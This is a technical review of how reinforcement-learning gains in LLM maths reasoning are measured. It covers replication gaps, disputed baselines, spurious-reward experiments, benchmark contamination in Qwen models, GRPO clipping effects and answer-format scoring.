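A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score. Miller recommends subtracting the scores problem by problem, because many of the same problems are usually hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. A trained model and its own baseline probably agree more than most pairs, so paired differences suit RL comparisons well. Pairing doesn't remove the uncertainty about whether training happened to help on the particular problems sampled.

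Miller warns against using greedy decoding to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a true-or-false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. At temperature 1, the between-prompt variance is 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so the within-prompt variance disappears but the between-prompt variance triples to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single sampled attempt, but more attempts per prompt can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the expected score. If the chances lie evenly between 1/3 and 1, it raises expected accuracy from 67% to 75%.

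### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models with one software package on one type of GPU. They averaged ten runs on the AIME and AMC tests and three on larger benchmarks, and gave each model a suitable chat template and its best decoding settings. Part of the results:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B (baseline)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
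| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (baseline)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B (baseline)** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 | 4.3 | 77.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

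Among the models that started from R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues credit only DeepScaleR with robust gains across benchmarks. Open-RS3's developers had reported 46.7% on AIME'24, or 14 of 30 problems, but the model averaged about 9 when retested. Its single-run scores had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The result for STILL-3 is less clear, because its 6-point lead on AIME'24 is larger than chance would usually produce with ten runs of each model, but its lead on AIME'25, the following year's exam, was only 1.7 points.

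A second group came to similar figures for the same models. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaged 32 attempts per problem under common settings:

| Model, on AIME'24 | Developers' score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
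| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Tu and colleagues measured some models above their published scores. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.6% on AIME'24, against a reported 50.0%, and one Nemotron model scored 85.7% on AMC'23, against a reported 79.3%. They caution that some developers had used a different metric or different decoding settings, so a gap doesn't always mean that a result failed to replicate. They consider it especially misleading to give the trained model many attempts per problem and the baseline only one or a few, because the trained model then gets credit for the extra attempts.

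Gains were larger and more consistent when training started from a base model. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 12 to 15 points. But Qwen's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9%, higher than any of the three RL models. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the main exception, beating the corresponding instruction-tuned model on five of six benchmarks.

The gains on AIME'24 often did not carry over to AIME'25. LIMR beat its baseline by 10.0 points on AIME'24 but trailed it by 0.9 on AIME'25. Oat-Zero's lead shrank from 7.3 points to 0.1, while DeepScaleR's barely changed, from 8.3 to 8.0. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that many RL methods overfitted to AIME'24.

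The drop in raw scores is weak evidence for this, because the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B also fell, from 20.7% to 8.7%. AIME'25 was evidently harder for these models, and a hard test can hide a real improvement. The shrinking leads are stronger evidence, but each is measured on only 30 problems. Gains from supervised training on a stronger model's solutions did carry over to AIME'25. OpenThinker, for example, scored about 18 points higher than the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on both exams. AIME'25 could therefore show improvement, although OpenThinker had learned from R1's reasoning and could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the Qwen2.5-Math models were limited to 4,096.

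Even DeepScaleR's gain depended on the number of attempts. On AIME'24 it beat its baseline by 9.0 points with one attempt each, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw no consistent loss of diversity in these results, and argued that pass@k fell only when pass@1 did too. In their own AMC'23 results, however, DeepScaleR's pass@1 rose by 6.1 points while pass@5 and pass@10 each fell by nearly 2. This pattern fits the interpretation in *DeepSeekMath* that training mainly brings out answers the model could already give.

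### An audit of seven papers

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an online essay about seven widely shared papers. One was the experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues that trained a model on a single algebra problem. Three others used the model's own confidence as the reward, instead of an answer key. Prabhu was also a senior author of *A Sober Look*, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

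Without rerunning the models, Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the figure from Qwen's official release or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported a much lower baseline. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was below the untrained model's score under better test conditions. Where a paper described its settings, Chandak and colleagues looked for the cause and suspected unsuitable temperatures, short output limits, programs that failed to find the answer, and prompts that didn't make the expected format clear.

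A second-hand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, gives some examples. In a paper on confidence rewards, the untrained model often failed to follow the answer format for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In other papers, the suspected fault was a decoding temperature of 0 or 0.1.

According to the same summary, the one-problem experiment raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from about 38 points to 22, still a striking result for one training problem. The higher baseline is also uncertain, because its three runs had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, more than twice what independent attempts at 500 problems should produce.

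Some of the comparisons put the trained models at a disadvantage. Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, while many of the RL papers tested their models without examples. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't entirely fair, but they argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

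### The 49% baseline

In the most contested case, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. They reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correctness. Their baseline was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same model, before this training, at 64.3%.

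Adding the reported gains to the 49% baseline puts the trained models at about 70% with random rewards and 78% with genuine ones. With a baseline of 64.3%, the gains would be only about 6 and 14 points, so random rewards would provide less than half the benefit of genuine ones, rather than nearly three quarters.

A commenter on the essay questioned whether 49% was too low, since Qwen's technical report gave the base model 55.4% on MATH, even with four worked examples. Chandak and colleagues replied that this figure was for the full MATH test set, while *Spurious Rewards* used MATH-500, and that other papers had put the model's MATH-500 score at about 64%. The reply is only partly convincing, because MATH-500 is a random sample of the full set, and the choice of problems would rarely change the score by 9 points. The prompt or the marking software probably accounts for much of the gap.

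The commenter's main objection was that the calculation mixes two test set-ups. The trained model's 70% comes from Shao and colleagues' set-up, and the untrained model's 64.3% comes from another. If the second set-up added 15 points to every model's score, the trained model would score about 85% and the gain would still be 21 points. The gain would be only 6 points if the second set-up raised the untrained model's score but not the trained model's.

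Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally retest all the models in the same way, but said they knew of no public release of the papers' trained weights. They asked whether reinforcement learning is really improving reasoning if different prompts and sampling settings can raise accuracy without training. The commenter came to the more modest view that the papers had given too little evidence for their conclusions but had not been shown to be wrong.

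Several results suggest that a better set-up would help the untrained model more than trained ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with genuine rewards. These scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78% that Shao and colleagues obtained with genuine rewards in their own set-up. If Hochlehnert and colleagues' set-up had raised every model's score by 15 points, scores above 90% would have been more likely. However, the training recipes differed, and none of the three models was trained with random rewards.

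The chat template may also affect the base model more than the trained one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowers the accuracy of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and concludes that papers using it probably underestimated the starting score. The format is unfamiliar to the base model, but the trained model has had hundreds of training steps with it, so part of the measured gain may come from adapting to the template.

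In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points by putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt. This worked better than every existing prompt they compared it with, including the one from *A Sober Look*, so neither 49% nor 64.3% is the model's true baseline. The placeholder text added nearly as much as training on random rewards did, which supports the critics' view that a gain of this size need not come from better reasoning. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026 still reports the original gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points.

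### What checkpoints and saved outputs can settle

Chandak and colleagues asked RL researchers to release their checkpoints (the saved weights of trained models) and the full text of every answer used to compute a reported score.

Anyone with the checkpoints can run the untrained and trained models under the same prompt, temperature and length limit, which would answer the commenter's objection. If the gap stays near 21 points in every reasonable set-up, the original result holds. If it falls to 6 whenever the untrained model gets a suitable prompt, most of the gain was adaptation to the test. Exact scores may still be hard to reproduce. The instructions with the *Spurious Rewards* code specify an A100 GPU to reproduce one set of scores exactly and an H200 for another.

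Saved answers are enough to check the scoring. Readers can count how many answers hit the length limit, calculate paired standard errors, and rescore the same text with different software. But saved answers can't show how a model would have responded at another temperature.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, generated new answers from released models and scored each answer several ways. Many scoring programs look for the final answer in a box, a formatting command common in mathematical writing. On one science question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxes credited only the trained model. On 500 questions from the same test, the trained model's measured gain was 30.6 points with such a program. The gain was 9.8 points with Lyu's program, which also accepts answers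 stated in plain text, and 1.0 with a third program that recognised still more of the base model's answers.

Lyu pooled results from four 7-billion-parameter models trained on maths and tested on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Marking programs from public code gave an average gain of 22.5 points, which fell to 4.0 when Lyu's program marked the same answers. About 82% of the gain came from a change in format. When language models read a sample of the answers instead, the estimate was 77%. These figures apply to Lyu's own prompts and choice of marking programs, so they don't measure how far any published result was inflated.

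Answer format doesn't explain every baseline dispute. In Lyu's tests on MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the untrained and the trained models boxed at least 96% of the answers that the program could read, and there was almost no format gain when programs scored the last box. The default prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in those tests already included an instruction to box the answer. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the same model only for producing a box raised its score by 13.8 points, so format probably did matter under their prompt. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe, Lyu estimated that format accounted for about 2% of the gain, with a margin of roughly 20 percentage points either way.

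## Benchmarks the base model had already memorised (summer 2025)

The dispute over the 49% baseline was about how much random rewards had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It did not explain why rewards that carry no information about mathematics would help at all. Researchers proposed several explanations over the summer of 2025. The most worrying for anyone relying on the usual benchmarks was that Qwen had memorised many of the test problems before reinforcement learning began.

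### Gains from meaningless rewards

Shao and colleagues published their experiments in June 2025. They trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on a separate collection of maths problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the rule for giving a reward:

| Reward | Rollouts that earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
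| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each one with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

To get the wrong answers, Shao and colleagues took the untrained model's most common answer to each problem and kept the problems where it was wrong. Some of these answers were close to the right ones, so the reward could still favour mostly sound working. As with the format reward, a rollout also had to state a readable final answer to earn this one, so only the random reward carried no information.

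The gains from random rewards can't be explained just by most of the rewarded answers being right. GRPO's advantages are relative, so if most rewarded attempts are right, most penalised ones are too. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 contain any reward, and the other groups don't change the model.

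The effect depended heavily on the model. Spurious rewards mostly left Llama models (from Meta) and OLMo models (from the Allen Institute for AI) unchanged or made them worse. The effect also varied by test. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, while true-answer rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on true answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

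### Completing a problem from its first words

In July, a team led from Fudan University published *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which compared two explanations. Qwen might have seen the test problems in its training data, or it might be so good at maths that even noisy training helped it. To check for contamination, the team cut off each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and let the model continue. They counted how often it reproduced the missing words exactly and how often its continuation contained the problem's correct answer.

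In one example, the model received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B invented a different question. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with greedy decoding and no chat template:

| Test | Problems | Qwen: exact completion from 60% | Llama: exact completion from 60% | Qwen: right answer from full problem | Qwen: right answer from 60% |
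|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% | 53.0% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |

Qwen had clearly memorised the text of many older problems. On AIME 2024, it answered 13.3% of problems correctly whether it was given the whole problem or only 80%, 60% or 40% of it, which is hard to explain without memorisation. On the two newest tests, the share of problems it could complete exactly from 60% of the text dropped to zero.

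The comparison with Llama is less informative for answers than for completions. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model that answered only 1.6% of the full MATH-500 problems in this set-up, so it was unlikely to answer many partial ones. Its instruction-tuned version answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% when given 60% of the text. Either some answers can be guessed from a partial problem or Llama had memorised a few too, but Qwen's 53.6% is far higher.

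A low score on this test doesn't show that a model is free of contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base, from the next generation, completed 43.6% of the problems exactly, while Qwen3-14B, which had further training, completed 7.4%. The further training may have left the memorised problems intact but made the model less likely to continue an unfinished question.

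### The effect of the template and the sampler

The Fudan team also measured each model's starting accuracy in four ways. They used either greedy decoding or an average of 16 samples (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20), each with and without the official chat template. The output limit was always 4,096 tokens. MATH-500 scores were:

| Model | Greedy, no template | Sampled, no template | Greedy, template | Sampled, template |
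|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 68.5 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 38.2 |

Sampling instead of greedy decoding lowered the Qwen base model's score by 2 to 4 points, while adding the template lowered it by about 20, roughly as much as training with random rewards raised it. When the team repeated Shao and colleagues' training, the apparent gain from spurious rewards mostly brought the model back to the level it had already reached without the template.

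The team read this as recall of memorised answers. The result alone shows only that the template hid some of the model's ability, which could equally have been skill. But the template also suppressed recall. Given 60% of each problem and using greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly 53.6% of the time without the template and 20.2% with it. A contamination test with an unsuitable prompt format can therefore miss a lot of memorisation, just as an accuracy test can underestimate a baseline.

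### Arithmetic problems that had never been published

If Qwen's skill at maths explained the gains, spurious rewards should also work on problems the model could not have seen. The Fudan team wrote a program called RandomCalculation to generate such problems. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then builds longer expressions by joining shorter ones with a randomly chosen addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The program produced 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps.

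The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be earned. For a model's answer a and a true answer b, the team used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586, an answer off by 0.5 gets a reward of about 0.75, and one off by 100 gets about 0.49. An answer of roughly the right size therefore gets nearly half the reward.

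The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation in each case. With rewards based on the true answer, the model improved steadily, and its average score passed the untrained model's average when only the best of 16 attempts at each problem counted. Random and wrong-answer rewards produced small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, but these faded on 10-step problems. The team attributed the gains to the model learning the answer format. Reversing the reward, so that better answers earned less, made performance collapse.

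The team concluded from this that mathematical strength was not the explanation and that contamination was the main cause. The first conclusion holds for a simple version of the strength hypothesis, in which a strong model benefits from spurious rewards on any maths. The second needs more support, because the arithmetic problems are not only newer than MATH-500 but also different in other ways.

### How clipping can favour likely tokens

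A model that has memorised answers still needs something to make it produce them, and random rewards don't favour right answers over wrong ones. Shao and colleagues suggested that the answers were brought out by clipping, the part of GRPO that discourages large changes to the model, and the Fudan team adopted this explanation.

Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout, and let the clip range be 0.2. Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally strong on average. Clipping removes the effect of a positive advantage once ρ exceeds 1.2, and of a negative advantage once ρ falls below 0.8. The average push on the token's probability is then

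- upwards if ρ is below 0.8, since only positive advantages still count
- zero if ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, since the two kinds cancel out
- downwards if ρ is above 1.2, since only negative advantages still count.

Clipping tends to bring a probability back when it has moved too far in either direction. Suppose a token starts at 0.85. Its lower limit is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 and its upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit and clipping never pushes it back down. Training corrects large falls in its probability but not rises, and over many rounds the probability tends to increase. This applies to any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either one. For a token that starts at 0.02, the limits are only 0.016 and 0.024.

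The bias arises only if the model is updated several times on the same batch of rollouts. With a single update, the new and old probabilities are still equal when the algorithm calculates the change, so clipping never applies.

To connect this to contamination, the Fudan team looked at the probabilities the model gave to numbers related to the final answer in 100 problems from each set. These were consistently high on MATH-500 before and after training, but more spread out on 10-step arithmetic, where 0.5 was a typical value. Random rewards would therefore strengthen the answers to MATH-500 problems but not those to the arithmetic problems. However, a high probability doesn't prove that the model memorised the answer, because the team measured the probabilities within complete solutions, where a number that follows from the working can also be nearly certain.

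### Is clipping really the cause?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues investigated the algorithm itself. They point out that every model earns the same expected score under random rewards, so an algorithm that follows the true gradient of that score should not push the model in any particular direction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms that are closer to this ideal. RLoo compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others and doesn't use clipping. Performance with both algorithms stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under true ones. Performance changed considerably with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that also uses clipping. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and harmed it with another.

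In another experiment, without a language model, an agent repeatedly chose between two options that paid equally well on average. An agent trained with GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start, while one trained with a simple policy-gradient method did not. This supports the view that GRPO can strengthen existing preferences without any useful reward. It doesn't explain why strengthening them should improve maths scores, and the varying results across seeds suggest that it doesn't always.

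The evidence on clipping conflicts. Shao and colleagues removed its effect either by deleting it from the algorithm or by changing the batch sizes so that each batch produced one update. On average, random rewards then gave no meaningful gain, though some runs with clipping deleted reached high scores by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite with the same model and similar settings. Their runs without clipping often improved, while clipping could reduce performance. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

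That calculation compares sizes but not directions. Under random rewards, the unclipped part keeps changing direction and tends to cancel out over time, while a small, consistent push adds up. The improvements without clipping are better evidence against the explanation. Both groups saw such improvements in individual runs, so chance probably plays a large part, and a single training run with random rewards is weak evidence.

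Chen and colleagues also argued that contamination can't explain the gains, because random rewards helped a Llama model that had been trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training collapsed. But their paper reports contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1. The starting score is also suspiciously low. A much smaller model trained on R1's solutions scored 84.9% when Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 8,192 in training, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish answers within the limit.

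Their theory has a similar gap, because it could explain why strong models remain stable under random rewards but not why they improve. It shows that random rewards disturb a model less when most of its answers are already right, since the model would also have learned less from true rewards.

### Existing habits instead of stored answers

Shao and colleagues favoured a different account, in which training brought out the model's existing habit of writing code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, though it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under most rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%. True rewards also raised it at first, but it later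 fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

The link between more code and higher accuracy could have been a coincidence, so the team changed the amount of code directly. They made answers begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved.

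The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did worse when it wrote code. It used code in 92.2% of its answers and scored 39.9% on those, against 61.5% on the rest. Across the rewards that changed how it reasoned, about 94% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words. Recall of stored answers does not easily explain this pattern, unless the model had stored them in different forms.

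Code reasoning explains only part of the effect. Rewarding wrong answers produced the same gain on MATH-500 even when answers containing Python earned no reward, though gains on harder tests shrank. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the Qwen maths models. Shao and colleagues present code as one example of a useful habit that training can strengthen. In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, they give more weight to clipping and write that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

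Memorised answers are also hard to distinguish from learned habits. The Fudan team found coherent reasoning and valid Python code in Qwen's solutions to partial problems, which suggested that the model had seen the problems with worked solutions. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, but stopped writing code when they gave the problems a different story. So the model wasn't only repeating stored answers, though its method seems to have depended on familiar wording.

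### Tasks the model can already do

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that what matters is whether the model is already good at a task, regardless of whether it has seen the test. They call this ability "model–task alignment" and measure it by pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems or logic puzzles and compared several rewards.

Their most useful tests were the Operation problems in KOR-Bench, a collection designed to rely little on prior knowledge. These problems define a new mathematical symbol and ask the model to calculate with it. Neither model completed any of them exactly from partial text. Some of the scores were:

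| Model and test | Before training | Random reward | Wrong-answer reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 62.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 76.0 |

On Operation, random rewards helped both models, even though they harmed the Llama model on maths. This is good evidence that spurious gains don't require memorised test problems. It also weakens the idea that such gains occur only in Qwen.

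Pass@k is less convincing as a predictor of when the gains will occur. Qwen started at 45.2% on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, and at only 27.2% on Operation, yet Wu and colleagues classed BH as a poor match for the model and Operation as a good one. They judged the match by success over several attempts, so they may be right, but baseline scores alone would have predicted the reverse. Counterfactual, which they also classed as a good match, improved with random rewards but not with wrong-answer ones. The account also describes when spurious rewards work but not how. It is compatible with the idea that training strengthens useful habits, since a capable model has more of them.

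### Learning from one problem

Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single algebra problem, and their experiment raises much the same question. The reward was genuine, but a model can hardly learn most of what MATH-500 covers from one problem.

Shao and colleagues used the same problem and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, nearly as much as with true rewards on the full training set. The method often failed on other model families, and it is sensitive to details. With Qwen2.5-7B, Shao and colleagues left out a term in the training objective that encourages varied answers, and they reached 54.8% on MATH-500. The model released by Wang and colleagues scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. Wang and colleagues had also noted that different models may need different problems.

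Wu and colleagues tested whether the choice of problem mattered. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.2% on MATH-500 after training on a problem chosen by Wang and colleagues' method, 58.7% and 63.0% after training on random selections, and 71.0% after training on the full set. Training on the full set with random rewards had reached 57.5%, so genuine rewards on very little data did only 1.2 to 7.7 points better. In both cases, most of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had.

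The difference was much larger on unfamiliar tasks. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, full training raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while training on a single puzzle chosen in the same way resulted in a score of 0.8%. The model had never solved that puzzle before training, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. When Wu and colleagues chose puzzles that the model sometimes solved, it improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on puzzles of other types.

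*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works better still. These broad gains are easier to explain by better use of general reasoning habits than by recall of maths answers, but they don't rule out contamination in the science tests.

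### Evidence from inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the model's internal workings, supported the memorisation account. The researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong-answer rewards, its perplexity fell on the reference answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problems and answers. They saw no such split on LiveMathBench, or in Llama and OLMo models, and interpreted the split as evidence of a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer.

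They then copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer. Up to about layer 20, copying signals from the layers that hold much of a model's factual knowledge reproduced most of the accuracy gain. This had little effect in Llama, but spurious rewards hadn't improved Llama's accuracy, so there was little gain to reproduce.

How the problems were selected is a bigger weakness. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model's answers would also change this way if it had started using a better method. The internal changes may therefore have caused the gain without being a mechanism for recalling answers.

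Yan and colleagues' results on LiveMathBench also point to some improvement beyond recall. Accuracy rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether it was trained with true, wrong-answer or random rewards. The researchers suggest that training helped the model set out its solutions and use abilities it already had.

### Which observations separate the explanations

The bias in GRPO could explain why a model changes under random rewards, while memorised answers or existing habits could explain why that change raises its score. Comparing GRPO with RLOO tests the first explanation but provides little evidence about the second. The clipping argument isn't needed for wrong-answer or format rewards, because they directly favour some answers over others.

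The best way to tell memory from habit is to test models on new problems where a useful habit could still help. AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench are new, and spurious gains were small on both, as expected if those gains come from memorisation. But both tests are also hard for these models, and a habit that helps with moderately difficult problems may not be enough for very hard ones. AIME 2025 is also a small test.

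Two results suggest that memorised answers are not the whole explanation. One is the improvement on Operation. The other is Yan and colleagues' finding that Minerva Math was one of the two tests on which spurious rewards most changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance, even though the model could complete almost none of its problems from 60% of the text. The model could have seen those problems in another wording, but the partial-text test provides no evidence that it did.

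RandomCalculation is a poor substitute for competition maths in this comparison. To solve a competition problem, the model has to find a method, and a habit such as writing code can help. An arithmetic expression already specifies every operation, so the difficulty is in carrying them out accurately. Random rewards should therefore bring little benefit here under the habit account too. The Fudan team's argument about clipping implies that random rewards should fail wherever the model is unsure of its answers, whether or not the problems are new. RandomCalculation also uses a graded reward, while MATH-500 answers are marked right or wrong.

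The generator is still a good way to check whether true rewards teach a skill. Its problems are certain to be new, their difficulty is adjustable, and the 300 validation problems were separate from the 700 used in training. A fairer test of contamination would use newly written competition problems about as easy as those in MATH-500, the same prompt format before and after training, and several seeds.

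On the evidence so far, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had certainly memorised much of MATH-500, and this probably contributed to its spurious gains on that benchmark. Part of the gain also came from recovering accuracy lost to the chat template and from using methods it had already learned. None of these requires the model to learn new mathematics. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. If a new reward adds 25 points to a Qwen model and a random reward adds 21 in the same set-up, only the 4-point difference is evidence for the new reward, and it may be no larger than the variation between seeds.

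## How test problems get into training, and how well they can be found

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was almost certainly trained on copies of many MATH-500 problems, but outsiders can't tell how the copies got into its training data. Test problems can enter at any stage of training, and some routes involve no copying.

### Pretraining text

Developers pretrain models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are freely available. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) lists several early cases. C4, a web corpus used to pretrain T5 and other models, contained the test sets of several benchmarks posted on GitHub. A bug in a filtering script let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data. OpenAI also accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, into GPT-4's training data, so it did not test the model on BIG-bench.

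Test questions can also reach a developer after a model's release. Researchers who test a commercial model over the internet send their questions to the company, which may use customers' inputs to improve the next version. Sainz and colleagues consider this a serious risk because companies have a commercial reason to retrain a model on tasks it does badly.

### Solutions written by a teacher model

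Before reinforcement learning, many developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger "teacher" model. This brings test problems into the training data if the developers give the teacher test questions to solve, or if the teacher has memorised some and repeats them when prompted for new ones. Sainz and colleagues warned about contaminated teachers in 2023 but did not measure any cases.

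Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions from an advanced reasoning model. In one version of the training data, they included half of the questions from six maths and science benchmarks. The model averaged 47.2% on those benchmarks when trained with the test questions and 38.4% when trained without them.

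### RL prompt sets

RLVR needs many problems with checkable answers, and the training problems come from the same contest archives as the test problems. DeepScaleR's developers trained on AIME problems up to 2023 and tested on the 2024 exam. DAPO-Math, another widely used training set, draws on a website that hosts past papers from the same contests. A small mistake in selecting years could put test problems in either set, though this doesn't mean that either contains any.

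MATH raises a different issue because it has two train-test splits. The original test set has 5,000 problems. The second split keeps 500 of these for testing, as MATH-500, and moves the other 4,500 into training. A model trained on the larger training set can still be tested on MATH-500, but it has already trained on 90% of the original test set.

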